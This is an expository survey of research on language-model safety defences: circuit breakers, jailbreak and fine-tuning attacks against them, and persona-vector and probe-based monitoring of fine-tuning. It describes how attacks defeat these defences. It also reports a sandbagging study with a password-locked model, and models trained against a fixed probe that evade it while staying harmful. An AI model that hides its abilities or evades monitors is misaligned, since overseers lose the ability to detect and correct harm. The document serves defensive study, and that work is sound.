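The first serious challenge concerned the input embedding attack, in which a person running the model replaces the embeddings of the prompt's tokens with any numbers, including ones that correspond to no word. Zou and colleagues tested this attack as a worst case, and its success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% were surprisingly low given how much freedom the attacker has.

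*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the evaluation with a stronger version of the attack, which had a 100% success rate on both models. Part of the increase came from generating 20 answers to each request and counting the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. The attack's other improvements alone gave success rates of 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers by hand and concluded that the judge had probably not inflated the success rates.

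Customers of a closed model can send only text, so they cannot carry out this attack, which requires choosing arbitrary embeddings. Zou and colleagues had already called the attacker unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agree that the test is a poor measure of the everyday security of closed models. The weakness is also not specific to circuit breakers, since the same attack reached a 100% success rate on three other models.

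The attack is realistic for open weights, because anyone who has them can run the model and feed it whatever numbers they like, without any retraining. Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. But the attack gets harmful output without changing any weights, so the ability must still have been there.

### Human testers and longer conversations

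Zou and colleagues say their original evaluation focused on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and receives one answer. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced human testers from Scale AI to hold longer conversations with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per attempt and used only a chat window. Up to three testers could try the same request.

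The table shows attack success on 240 HarmBench requests. In the middle column, a request counts as a success for the attacker if any of six automated attacks worked on it. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its hidden states, much as Vaccine does. DeRTa teaches a model to refuse even after an answer has begun.

| Defence | Automated attacks | Human testers |
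|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% |

Circuit breakers withstood the human testers better than the other three defences, but still failed on about half of the requests. Cygnet's result was more surprising, because it had seemed almost unbreakable. It was safer than ordinary circuit breakers against automated attacks but less safe against people, so a developer who relied on automated tests would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

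Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly. The human testers could use several turns, and some requests had more than one tester, while some of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals. The 0% for Cygnet comes from Zou and colleagues' paper and may reflect different settings. The human figures are probably not inflated, though, because a human reviewer and then GPT-4o had to approve each success.

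More than 90% of the successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) also found that circuit breakers did not generalise well to multi-turn conversations. This may be partly because the training data consists of short requests and answers. A long conversation could lead the model to harmful content through hidden states unlike those the training data produces.

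The human tests also revealed a problem that did not show up in the ability scores. Some testers reported that particular words set off the gibberish even in innocent questions, and that a conversation seldom recovered afterwards. Most of them were searching for weaknesses, so they probably met this problem more often than ordinary users would. But gibberish, unlike a refusal, may leave a user unsure what went wrong. Cygnet's public chat site handled this by ending the conversation when the breaker triggered. This may also have helped as a defence, because the testers' success rate rose from 70.4% to 77.5% when they could continue past that point.

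### Whether circuit breakers survive fine-tuning

The training objective for circuit breakers isn't designed to make them resist fine-tuning. Its two losses specify how the model should behave with its current weights, and neither limits how quickly further training could change that behaviour. Zou and colleagues did not claim that it was designed for this, but the limitation matters because they released their defended models openly and other researchers have used circuit breaking to defend open-weight models.

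The most favourable result comes from *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026), a study of sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during a test. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, to answer school science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then added circuit breakers that rerouted its hidden states when the password was missing, and tried to recover the ability without the password.

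The researchers measured recovery as a share of the gap between the model's accuracy with and without the password. If accuracy is 90% with the password and 10% without it, a method that raises accuracy without the password to 25% has recovered 15 of 80 points, or 19%. On the model without circuit breakers, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap. On the version with circuit breakers, none of the main methods, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. The researchers' own method, which edits hidden states, fell from 99% to −11%, which means it slightly reduced accuracy.

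The ability was still in the model, and Le and colleagues describe it as "gated, not destroyed". With the password, accuracy stayed within four points of its original ceiling, and removing the LoRA matrices that contained the circuit breakers restored the earlier behaviour.

The rerouting loss can reach 0 even when the harmful states keep all their information. Suppose training turns every harmful state by 90 degrees, so that (3,4) becomes (−4,3) and (1,2) becomes (−2,1). Each new state is at right angles to the old one, so the loss is 0, but turning every state back by 90 degrees would recover the originals. Le and colleagues tried a more flexible version of this repair, using a fixed linear map. The map could reconstruct the unlocked states fairly accurately, but the model's answers didn't improve. They attribute this to the later layers, which reroute the repaired states again.

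They also tested a circuit-broken model that another team had released. Their method appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at the letter the model chose in a multiple-choice question, but 35% when they also required coherent text. Circuit breakers disrupt the writing of an answer, so a test based only on the chosen letter can miss most of their effect.

Three other studies suggest the opposite. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared rerouting with seven other methods, including RepNoise, for suppressing knowledge relevant to biological weapons in Llama 3 8B. Rerouting gave the best balance between removing this knowledge and preserving general ability. It lowered accuracy from 70% to 26% on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, and the best prompt attack raised accuracy only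 to 28%. The best attack that altered the model's weights or hidden states raised it to 66%, recovering about nine tenths of the lost accuracy.

Fine-tuning was generally the most effective of these attacks, and it took little training. The paper gives a maximum of 16 steps and 128 examples, although its appendix lists runs with up to 50 steps and 400 examples. In one run, a single step on biology papers without the hazardous content raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. As in the tests of RepNoise and TAR, the models must have retained much of what the defence was meant to remove.

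Che and colleagues also attacked the circuit-broken Llama 3 that Zou and colleagues released, which makes this the most direct test of the original defence. Their fine-tuning used at most 64 harmful examples and 16 steps. It produced more harmful compliance than the best of five prompt attacks, both in this model and in each of the seven other safety-trained models compared.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) included the same released model in a larger comparison of 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. For each combination of model and attack, they searched 40 training configurations for the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74.

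Eight of the nine attacks were forms of fine-tuning. The ninth targeted embeddings, a type of attack that had already defeated circuit breakers in 2024, so the worst score alone does not prove that fine-tuning was responsible. But Hossain and colleagues found that the most severe attack was typically a form of fine-tuning. The limit on lost knowledge also rules out that the models were just too damaged to refuse.

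Further training on harmless data can undo circuit breakers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied them to a model with 6.9 billion parameters to suppress knowledge related to biological threats, and the defence quickly stopped working when the model was trained further on Wikipedia articles. This training doesn't penalise the model for losing the rerouting, so a small change made in a short final stage of training is probably easy to disturb, whatever the new data contains.

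The low recovery that Le and colleagues measured is therefore the exception. Their experiment used a much smaller model and a password that hid an ordinary skill. They used fine-tuning mainly as a comparison for their own method, whereas Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings. Any of these differences could explain the result. For the use that Zou and colleagues intended, the tests on their released model are stronger evidence. In those tests, a short run of fine-tuning did more damage than any of the prompt attacks.

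O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers are more useful in open models as a supplement to data filtering. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and then trained models from scratch. These models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, though the later rescaling experiment by Rosati and colleagues suggests that this resistance depends on how the attacker trains. However, a filtered model could still answer dangerous questions if the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, because they disrupt the processing of harmful content wherever it comes from. Every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passage.

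## Monitoring fine-tuning with persona vectors and probes

Circuit breakers change what a model does once it starts to write something harmful. A provider can also leave the model as it is, monitor its hidden states during a customer's fine-tuning, and stop or test a run that is going wrong. It can do this with probes or with persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits such as malice or flattery. Reading hidden states takes much less compute than generating and judging hundreds of answers at every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

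In one independent test, a monitor based on a single persona vector caught 96% of the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Probe failures can be harder to notice. When researchers trained models to score well on a fixed probe, the probe stopped flagging harmful answers, but the models kept writing them.

### How a persona vector is extracted

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

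1. A language model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait. It answers some under instructions to display the trait and others under instructions to display its opposite.
2. A second language model acts as judge and discards answers that do not follow the instructions.
3. The program runs the remaining answers through the model under study and averages the hidden states over all the answer tokens, separately for each set and each layer.
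4. It subtracts one average from the other.

The result for a given layer is

v = average state with the trait − average state without it

A persona vector comes from the same subtraction as the refusal direction, but it uses activations from the answer rather than the end of the prompt, and compares ways of answering rather than kinds of request. The method needs only a description of the trait and a language model to write the examples, so a provider can make a vector for almost any trait it can describe.

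### Measuring movement along the vector

To monitor a fine-tuning run, the provider passes a fixed set of prompts through each checkpoint, averages the hidden states, and measures how far the average has moved along the vector since the start:

shift = (current average − original average) · v̂

Here v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1. If v̂ is (0,1) and the average state moves from (3,4) to (7,5), the L2 distance is about 4.1, but the shift along v̂ is 1. The shift ignores movement in other directions. This is its main advantage over total drift, which is a poor guide to harm.

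In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well the shift predicts emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model give dangerous answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA and measured the hidden states on 115 neutral prompts every ten steps. GPT-4o judged the models' answers to a separate set of questions, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

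The researchers fitted each monitor on four training datasets and tested it on three others, which gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. One monitor used the shift along an "evil" persona vector. The researchers' own monitor used seven directions together: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and confidence.

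| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along the "evil" vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Shifts along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| L2 distance from the original model | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector therefore contained much of the information needed to detect the change. It missed far fewer dangerous checkpoints than total drift did, but was prone to false alarms.

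The better result in the second row came partly from the seven directions and partly from how that monitor turned the shifts into a prediction. It used a random forest, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, while the persona monitor used a linear formula. With a linear formula, the seven directions missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints, more than the single vector did, and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones. The choice of traits also mattered, since seven style directions, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints even with a random forest.

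False alarms would be a bigger problem for a real provider, because dangerous checkpoints would probably be much rarer than in this test, where they made up nearly half the total. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 checkpoints are dangerous. With the error rates in the table, the persona monitor would catch 96 of them but also flag about 2,500 safe ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. The seven-trait monitor would catch 98 and flag about 200 safe ones, so about a third of its alarms would be real.

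### Why harmless training sets off alarms

Fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden states whatever the data contains, and part of that shift can happen to lie along a persona vector. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured the shift in 24 versions of Qwen3 8B, each trained to show a different trait. On 50 neutral prompts, the average hidden state moved in a broadly similar direction in all 24 versions. A shared axis accounted for about half the length of each shift, and the cosine similarity was positive for all 276 pairs of shifts, even between traits with opposite effects on behaviour.

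Subtracting the shared axis did not solve the problem, because pairs of opposite traits, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, were then no more opposed in hidden-state space than random pairs. The average movement of a model's hidden states is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what ordinary fine-tuning does to that model.

In a more controlled comparison, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model once on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and once on harmless answers to the same questions. Harmless training moved the internal states 72% as far as dangerous training did in the Llama model and 65% as far in the Qwen model. The seven-trait monitor still flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones, because it used the pattern across the seven traits as well as the size of the movement.

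The monitor rarely gave early warning. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised its first alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. A provider could use it to avoid constant testing, but not to reliably predict dangerous behaviour.

### Scoring training data in advance

Persona vectors can also rank a customer's data before training starts. The score that Chen and colleagues proposed, the projection difference, compares the answer in the training data with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt:

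score = v · (state on the training answer − state on the model's own answer)

Suppose the training answer has a projection of 5 onto the "evil" vector. If the model's own answer has a projection of 1, the score is the difference, 4, and the example would probably teach the model something new. If the model's own answer also has a projection of 5, the score is 0, because the model already answers that way. A simpler version, the vector filter, doesn't use the model's own answer, so it would give a score of 5 in both cases.

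Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concept Influence* that the projection difference approximates a slower method based on gradients. One of the approximation's several simplifications amounts to assuming that a training step on one text moves the hidden states for every other text in the same way. This assumption is more plausible if the training data resembles the questions the provider will use to judge the model.

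Their experiments fit this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. For harmful medical advice and extreme opinions, which are fairly close to the questions used to test for "evil" answers, the scores based on hidden states did better than standard influence functions, an established gradient-based method. For school mathematics with deliberate mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference became less reliable. Concept influence, which combines a persona vector with gradients, did best overall.

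| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept influence | 1,170 seconds |

The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model must generate its own answer to every prompt. But it was about eight times as fast as the gradient methods, whose times don't include a compute-heavy preparatory calculation.

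Kowal and colleagues also filtered a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Training a base version of Qwen2 7B on all of it raised a measure of instruction-following from 38 to 67, and the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same 67 and an "evil" score of 0.8. The filtering was efficient, but the full dataset had raised the "evil" score only slightly. Part of the difference may come from using less data, since the "evil" score generally rose with the amount of training data.

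### How preventative steering works

If the provider wants to keep the data but not the trait, it can use preventative steering. During fine-tuning, the program adds a multiple of the persona vector to the hidden states at one layer:

steered state = h + c × v

The number c sets the strength of the push. Pushing the model towards malice during training can prevent malice afterwards, because the vector supplies the shift that the weights would otherwise learn from the data. The provider removes the vector after training.

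Suppose a model's hidden states extend 1 unit along the trait direction, and fitting the training data requires 4. Ordinary training changes the weights until the states extend 4 units. If the program adds a vector of 3 units along that direction during training, the steered states already extend 4, so fitting the data doesn't require the weights to change along that direction. Once the program stops adding the vector, the states return to 1.

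A larger addition can cause training to weaken the trait. If the program adds 5 units, the states start at 6, which is above the level that fits the data. Training then lowers the weights' own contribution from 1 to −1, so the finished model shows less of the trait than the original.

Grant and colleagues found partial support for this account. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B on malicious answers, the training signal normally pushed the hidden states further along the "evil" vector. Adding the vector reversed this push. Forcing the signal in either direction changed how much of the trait the model learned, as the account predicts. But when they removed the signal along the vector, preventative steering still gave some protection, though less than before, so other effects must contribute.

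By the same reasoning, steering away from a bad trait during training should make the finished model worse. If the program subtracts 3 units in the example, the weights have to supply 7 to reach the required 4, and the model keeps all 7 after training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports this effect in an experiment by another team. Steering away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning on medical data raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. The experiment covered one 7B model, with one run per condition.

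Preventative steering is often likened to vaccination, and like the defence called Vaccine, it disturbs the hidden states during training and removes the disturbance afterwards. Vaccine does this on safety data before any customer fine-tunes the model, while preventative steering does it during training on the customer's own data. Vaccine's disturbance makes safe answers harder to give, whereas preventative steering makes the bad answers easier to give. Preventative steering also requires the trait to be specified in advance. Vaccine doesn't, because its disturbance is calculated from the loss.

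### How much of the trait it prevents

Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to behave maliciously to the training prompts and leaves it out after training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on moderately and intensely malicious answers, then had GPT-4.1-mini rate the model's answers to 20 open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for malice.

| Training | Moderately malicious data | Intensely malicious data |
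|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.3 | 91.7 |
| Preventative steering (c = 2) | 1.3 | 33.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 2.0 | 31.6 |

The effect depended on the vector's direction. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

The two defences differed more when the model was already malicious. The researchers took a model trained on the intense data and trained it further on the same data. Its score ended 61.0 points lower with preventative steering than without a defence, but only 0.7 points lower with inoculation prompting. The overshoot in the example would produce a reduction below the starting level.

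Preventative steering also blocked some harmless learning. In another test, the malicious answers were all in capital letters, a habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. The model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals without a defence, and 50.8% with steering at a strength of 2. Strengths of 3 or more removed nearly all the malice, but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. A customer might likewise lose part of what they were paying to teach the model.

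### Effects on capability and refusals

Alternatively, the provider can steer after training by subtracting the vector whenever the model answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. In follow-up experiments in September 2025, Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering instead because it better preserved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) then checked whether preventative steering also preserved refusals.

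They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the trained models scored between 89% and 100% for the trait. The table shows the trait scores at strength 3, and the share of harmful HarmBench requests the models answered at strengths 0 and 3.

| Model and trait | Trait score with most steering | Harmful requests answered |
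|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering largely preserved capability. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points over any range of strengths, and the answers stayed coherent. But steering removed much less of the trait than it had in the malice experiments, and for hallucination it changed refusals far more than the trait itself. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths of 1.25 or less, when the hallucination score was still above 96%.

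One possible reason is that the hallucination vector overlaps with refusal. The examples without the trait presumably include many answers in which the model admits it does not know, and Joad and colleagues found that such replies share features with refusals of harmful requests. Training against a push towards hallucination could then also strengthen refusals. Without steering, the hallucination data had badly weakened refusals, so the steering may just have prevented some of that damage.

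The side effects were smaller and less predictable with sycophancy. On Qwen2.5 14B, the HarmBench result did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. A provider that checked only MMLU and the trait score would have missed this. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Steering after training pushed the scores for both traits below 6% on every model. It usually kept coherence above 89%, but on Llama it fell to 40% when Tang and colleagues steered against hallucination. These results can't be fairly compared with the much worse ones for preventative steering, because the researchers applied steering after training to the original models, which had trait scores of only 4% to 34%, and did not measure its effect on MMLU. The results therefore do not show which method a provider should prefer for a model that has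 already learned a trait.

### Whether the directions survive training

All these uses assume that a direction found in one version of a model means the same thing in a later version. There is some evidence that this holds for persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors at various points in the initial training of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, and even the early ones could steer the finished chat model. The training that turned the base model into an assistant evidently changed how strongly the traits appeared without replacing the directions behind them.

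A vector that still steers a model after fine-tuning may not be a well-calibrated monitor. Adding a large vector can produce the trait even if it only approximately matches the model's current direction for that trait, but a monitor has to distinguish small differences. The refusal direction, for example, can rotate considerably during fine-tuning.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested probes on attacked models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on either ten openly harmful examples or ten obedience examples, known as identity-shifting data. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

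Before the attacks, the researchers built a difference-in-means probe for each layer. They then applied the probes unchanged to the attacked models, at the last token of the prompt. From about layer 14, the probes still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in both models, although the models now answered most of the harmful ones. The probes worked almost as well as before in every layer after the identity-shifting attack, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond layer 19 after the openly harmful attack.

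Leong and colleagues distinguish three stages of refusal. The model recognises that a request is harmful, turns that recognition into the opening of a refusal, and finishes the refusal without slipping into a harmful answer. They traced the first part of this process by copying hidden states from a harmful request, such as one about a bomb, into a nearly identical harmless one about a pie, and checking which copies made the model refuse. Information about the harmful word reached the chat template around layer 10 and the last token around layer 14, and later layers turned it into a refusal.

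Fine-tuning can break the process at any of these points. Training on openly harmful examples interfered with the signal in the later layers, while training on identity-shifting examples left the signal intact but still changed the opening words. Given the beginning of a refusal, both attacked models struggled to continue it, and the one trained on identity-shifting data almost always wrote harmful content instead.

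A probe in the middle layers can therefore still detect whether a request is harmful after it has stopped predicting whether the model will refuse. Cao and colleagues later found a similar result after harmless fine-tuning. A provider may still be able to use such a probe to block harmful requests that the model no longer refuses, but it is dangerous to use the probe to certify a fine-tuned model as safe.

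### What happens when a model trains against its monitor

The attacks in the 2024 study were not designed to evade the probes. Monitoring is harder when training rewards the model for changing what the monitor measures, as happens when a developer uses a probe's score as a training signal. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that developers should never train on such signals, because a model may learn to evade the monitor without behaving better.

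In September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) put this to the test. The researchers started with two models that rarely refused, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed. They fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, using the hidden states at layer 19. At each of up to 50 training steps, the model wrote answers to 16 prompts, half of them harmful, and the probe gave every answer token a score z. Positive scores meant harmful. The loss was

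loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

Before averaging, a token adds 0 to the first term if its score is −1 or below, and 3 if its score is 2. The second term is the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary conversations, which discourages other changes.

The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe. A fixed probe stayed the same throughout, a continuously updated probe received further training after every change to the model, and a retrained probe started from scratch each time. The table gives StrongREJECT scores (from 0 to 1) on 40 plainly worded harmful requests, for a single linear probe.

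| Probe | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With the fixed probe, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero while the models stayed harmful. The hidden states for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted in the direction that lowered the probe's score. Suppose the probe gives harmful answers an average score of 2 and harmless ones −2, and flags anything above 0. If training lowers every score by 5, the averages become −3 and −7. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the probe no longer flags typical harmful answers. Shifting every score was an easy way to reduce the loss, because the loss penalised high scores on all answers, including answers to harmless prompts.

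In such a case, a provider might repair the monitor just by moving the threshold. But when training continued against an updated probe, the updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction as they followed the hidden states. At 90 degrees, the original probe would measure something unrelated to what the new one measures, and no change of threshold could fix the original probe.

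After training against updated probes, the models still represented harmful text differently from harmless text. The researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models and measured their AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. It was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the starting models. These figures come mainly from answers in an existing dataset, so they mostly measure how well probes detect harm in text the models read, which is not quite the same as detecting it in text the models write. In one case, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe.

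### The cost and limits of retraining a probe

Retraining the probe does not require new labels, because the researchers reused the same 1,500 labelled answers and only recomputed their hidden states. A single linear probe took 5,000 optimisation steps to fit initially and 2,000 after each change to the model, or about 100,000 more steps over a full run. Retraining from scratch after each change would take about 250,000. Each step takes little compute because a linear probe on these models has only about 4,000 weights. Running the labelled answers through the changing model 50 times probably takes more compute than fitting the probe. A provider that only wanted to monitor a customer's run could refit the probe at occasional checkpoints instead.

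The method also made Qwen3 14B more honest. The model avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure in 47% of test cases before training, 63% after training against a single probe per layer, and 75% after training against several linear probes per layer. Its answers remained coherent.

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' answers to harmful requests. The models more often changed the subject, gave instructions that left out important parts, or produced broken text, much like models trained with circuit breakers. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the probes and tried to evade them.

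The safety gains disappeared quickly under further fine-tuning. After training on 400 harmless conversations, the StrongREJECT score of one probe-trained Llama model rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary chat version of Llama 3 8B stayed at about 0.1. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that later training easily overrides the small LoRA update containing the new behaviour. So a probe can help a developer shape a model, but using it this way does not protect the model from fine-tuning on a customer's data.

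### Drift from one checkpoint to the next

A provider without a reliable trait vector or probe might simply watch for sudden changes. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, measured how much hidden states moved between checkpoints 50 steps apart:

drift = 1 − cos(current state, state 50 steps earlier)

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on six datasets. Four were ordinary (general instructions, electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity), and two were openly harmful. Drift generally declined during training as the models settled. The success of an attack on the models' input embeddings varied between checkpoints with no consistent trend.

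A monitor that compares only neighbouring checkpoints can miss a slow, steady change, so a falling value does not mean that the model is returning to its original state. Suppose a hidden state turns by 5 degrees in the same direction over each of ten intervals. The drift over each interval is only 0.004, but the state ends up 50 degrees from where it started, a drift of 0.36.

Fine-tuning on the ordinary datasets did little damage in this study. On average, three jailbreak attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on the original model, 20.0% to 21.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 42.5% and 61.7% after harmful fine-tuning. With 80 test requests, the rises after ordinary fine-tuning amount to only one to three more successes per attack on average. The researchers also stopped training once the loss reached a set level, which may have kept the changes small.

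Pandey and colleagues argue from a statistical analysis that drift explains why some datasets do more damage than others, and estimate that it accounts for 93% of the effect of toxic language in the prompts. But the analysis covers only six datasets, two of them deliberately harmful, so it cannot reliably separate drift from everything else that distinguishes harmful data.

### Using monitors in practice

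Nghiem and colleagues recommend using their monitor to decide when to run a full safety test, not to replace it. Most of the work comes at the start, when the provider has to fine-tune models on several datasets and judge their answers to learn what a dangerous shift looks like. After that, each checkpoint needs only 115 prompts and a few projections.

The data used to build the monitor has to include the right examples, because a monitor built from few dangerous runs cannot be expected to recognise new ones. When the researchers removed all the harmful-advice datasets, the monitor missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme sports data, it missed 68.0%.

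Changes in the model or the training method also caused failures. Monitors fitted on LoRA runs missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints when the same models underwent full fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5 14B, a monitor fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and refitting it for that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. When the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor was unreliable even after refitting. None of these tests included a customer who deliberately hid a backdoor in the data.

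## Six defences under longer fine-tuning

Monitoring helps only while a provider controls the training. A developer that releases a model's weights has to build in any protection beforehand, and whoever downloads the model decides how long to train it. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences of this kind by extending a harmful fine-tuning attack to far more harmful data than most of the defences' original tests used. The attack made the model more harmful in all 72 defended runs, though one defence kept harm low on one model.

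### Two strategies and four kinds of loss

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen published defences into two strategies. Twelve, including Vaccine, RepNoise and TAR, try to block harmful learning, so that the model stays safe or takes much longer to become harmful. The researchers call this strategy anchoring. The other three use self-destruction, which tries to make harmful learning destroy the model's general abilities. An attacker may still remove the refusals but should end up with a model too damaged to help.

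The paper also groups the defences into four templates by the loss they minimise before release. In the simplified formulas below, w is the model's weights, L is the ordinary loss on safe and useful answers, and λ is the strength of an added term.

| Template | What training minimises | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w, δ) | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
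| Altered representations | L(w) + λ × D(harmful hidden states, target) | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | L(w) + λ × R(w′) | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling | L(w) + λ × cos(g_harm, g_benign) | SEAM, SDD |

KT-IPA appears twice because it combines two templates. LoX strengthens the weight changes that earlier safety training made. It involves no extra training, but it has the same aim as the other defences in its row.

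The bounded-perturbation template prepares the model for the worst disturbance δ up to a maximum size ρ. Suppose ρ is 1 and each fine-tuning step moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction. The weights reach the limit after 100 steps, and the defence training gives no assurance about any further steps.

Defences that alter representations move the hidden states for harmful text towards a target such as random noise, and D measures the remaining distance. They act before the model is released, and later training can change the hidden states again.

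A simulated attack takes one or more harmful training steps from w to new weights w′, and R scores the resulting model. Some defences use R to penalise an increase in harmfulness, while CTRAP uses it to penalise a model that still works after the attack.

Coupling makes a model lose ability as it learns from harmful data. It works through g_harm and g_benign, the gradients of the loss on harmful and harmless data. Suppose g_harm is (1, 0) and g_benign is (−0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is −0.8. A step of 0.1 against g_harm lowers the loss on harmful data by about 0.1 but raises the loss on harmless data by about 0.08. SEAM minimises this cosine directly, while SDD tries to get a similar effect through its choice of training data.

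### Perturbing the weights: VAA and SAM-unlearning

Vaccine disturbs a model's hidden states during safety training. VAA and SAM-unlearning disturb the weights instead, which is closer to what an attacker's training does.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, found that fine-tuning makes a model forget some safety examples much more readily than others, and that these examples largely stay the same from task to task. Their method, VAA, starts with a trial attack on a safety-trained model, using general instructions mixed with 10% harmful data. Any safety example whose answer turns harmful during the trial goes into a "vulnerable" group. The main safety training then draws more often from whichever group the model currently handles worse, and shifts the weights in the direction that most raises that group's loss. The training objective for a group is

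(1 − λ) × loss(w) + λ × loss(w + δ)

where λ grows from 0 to 1, so the model learns the safe answers first and then learns to keep them under disturbance. After fine-tuning on SST2 with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 20.0% with VAA, 26.4% with VAA but no grouping, and 32.9% with ordinary safety training.

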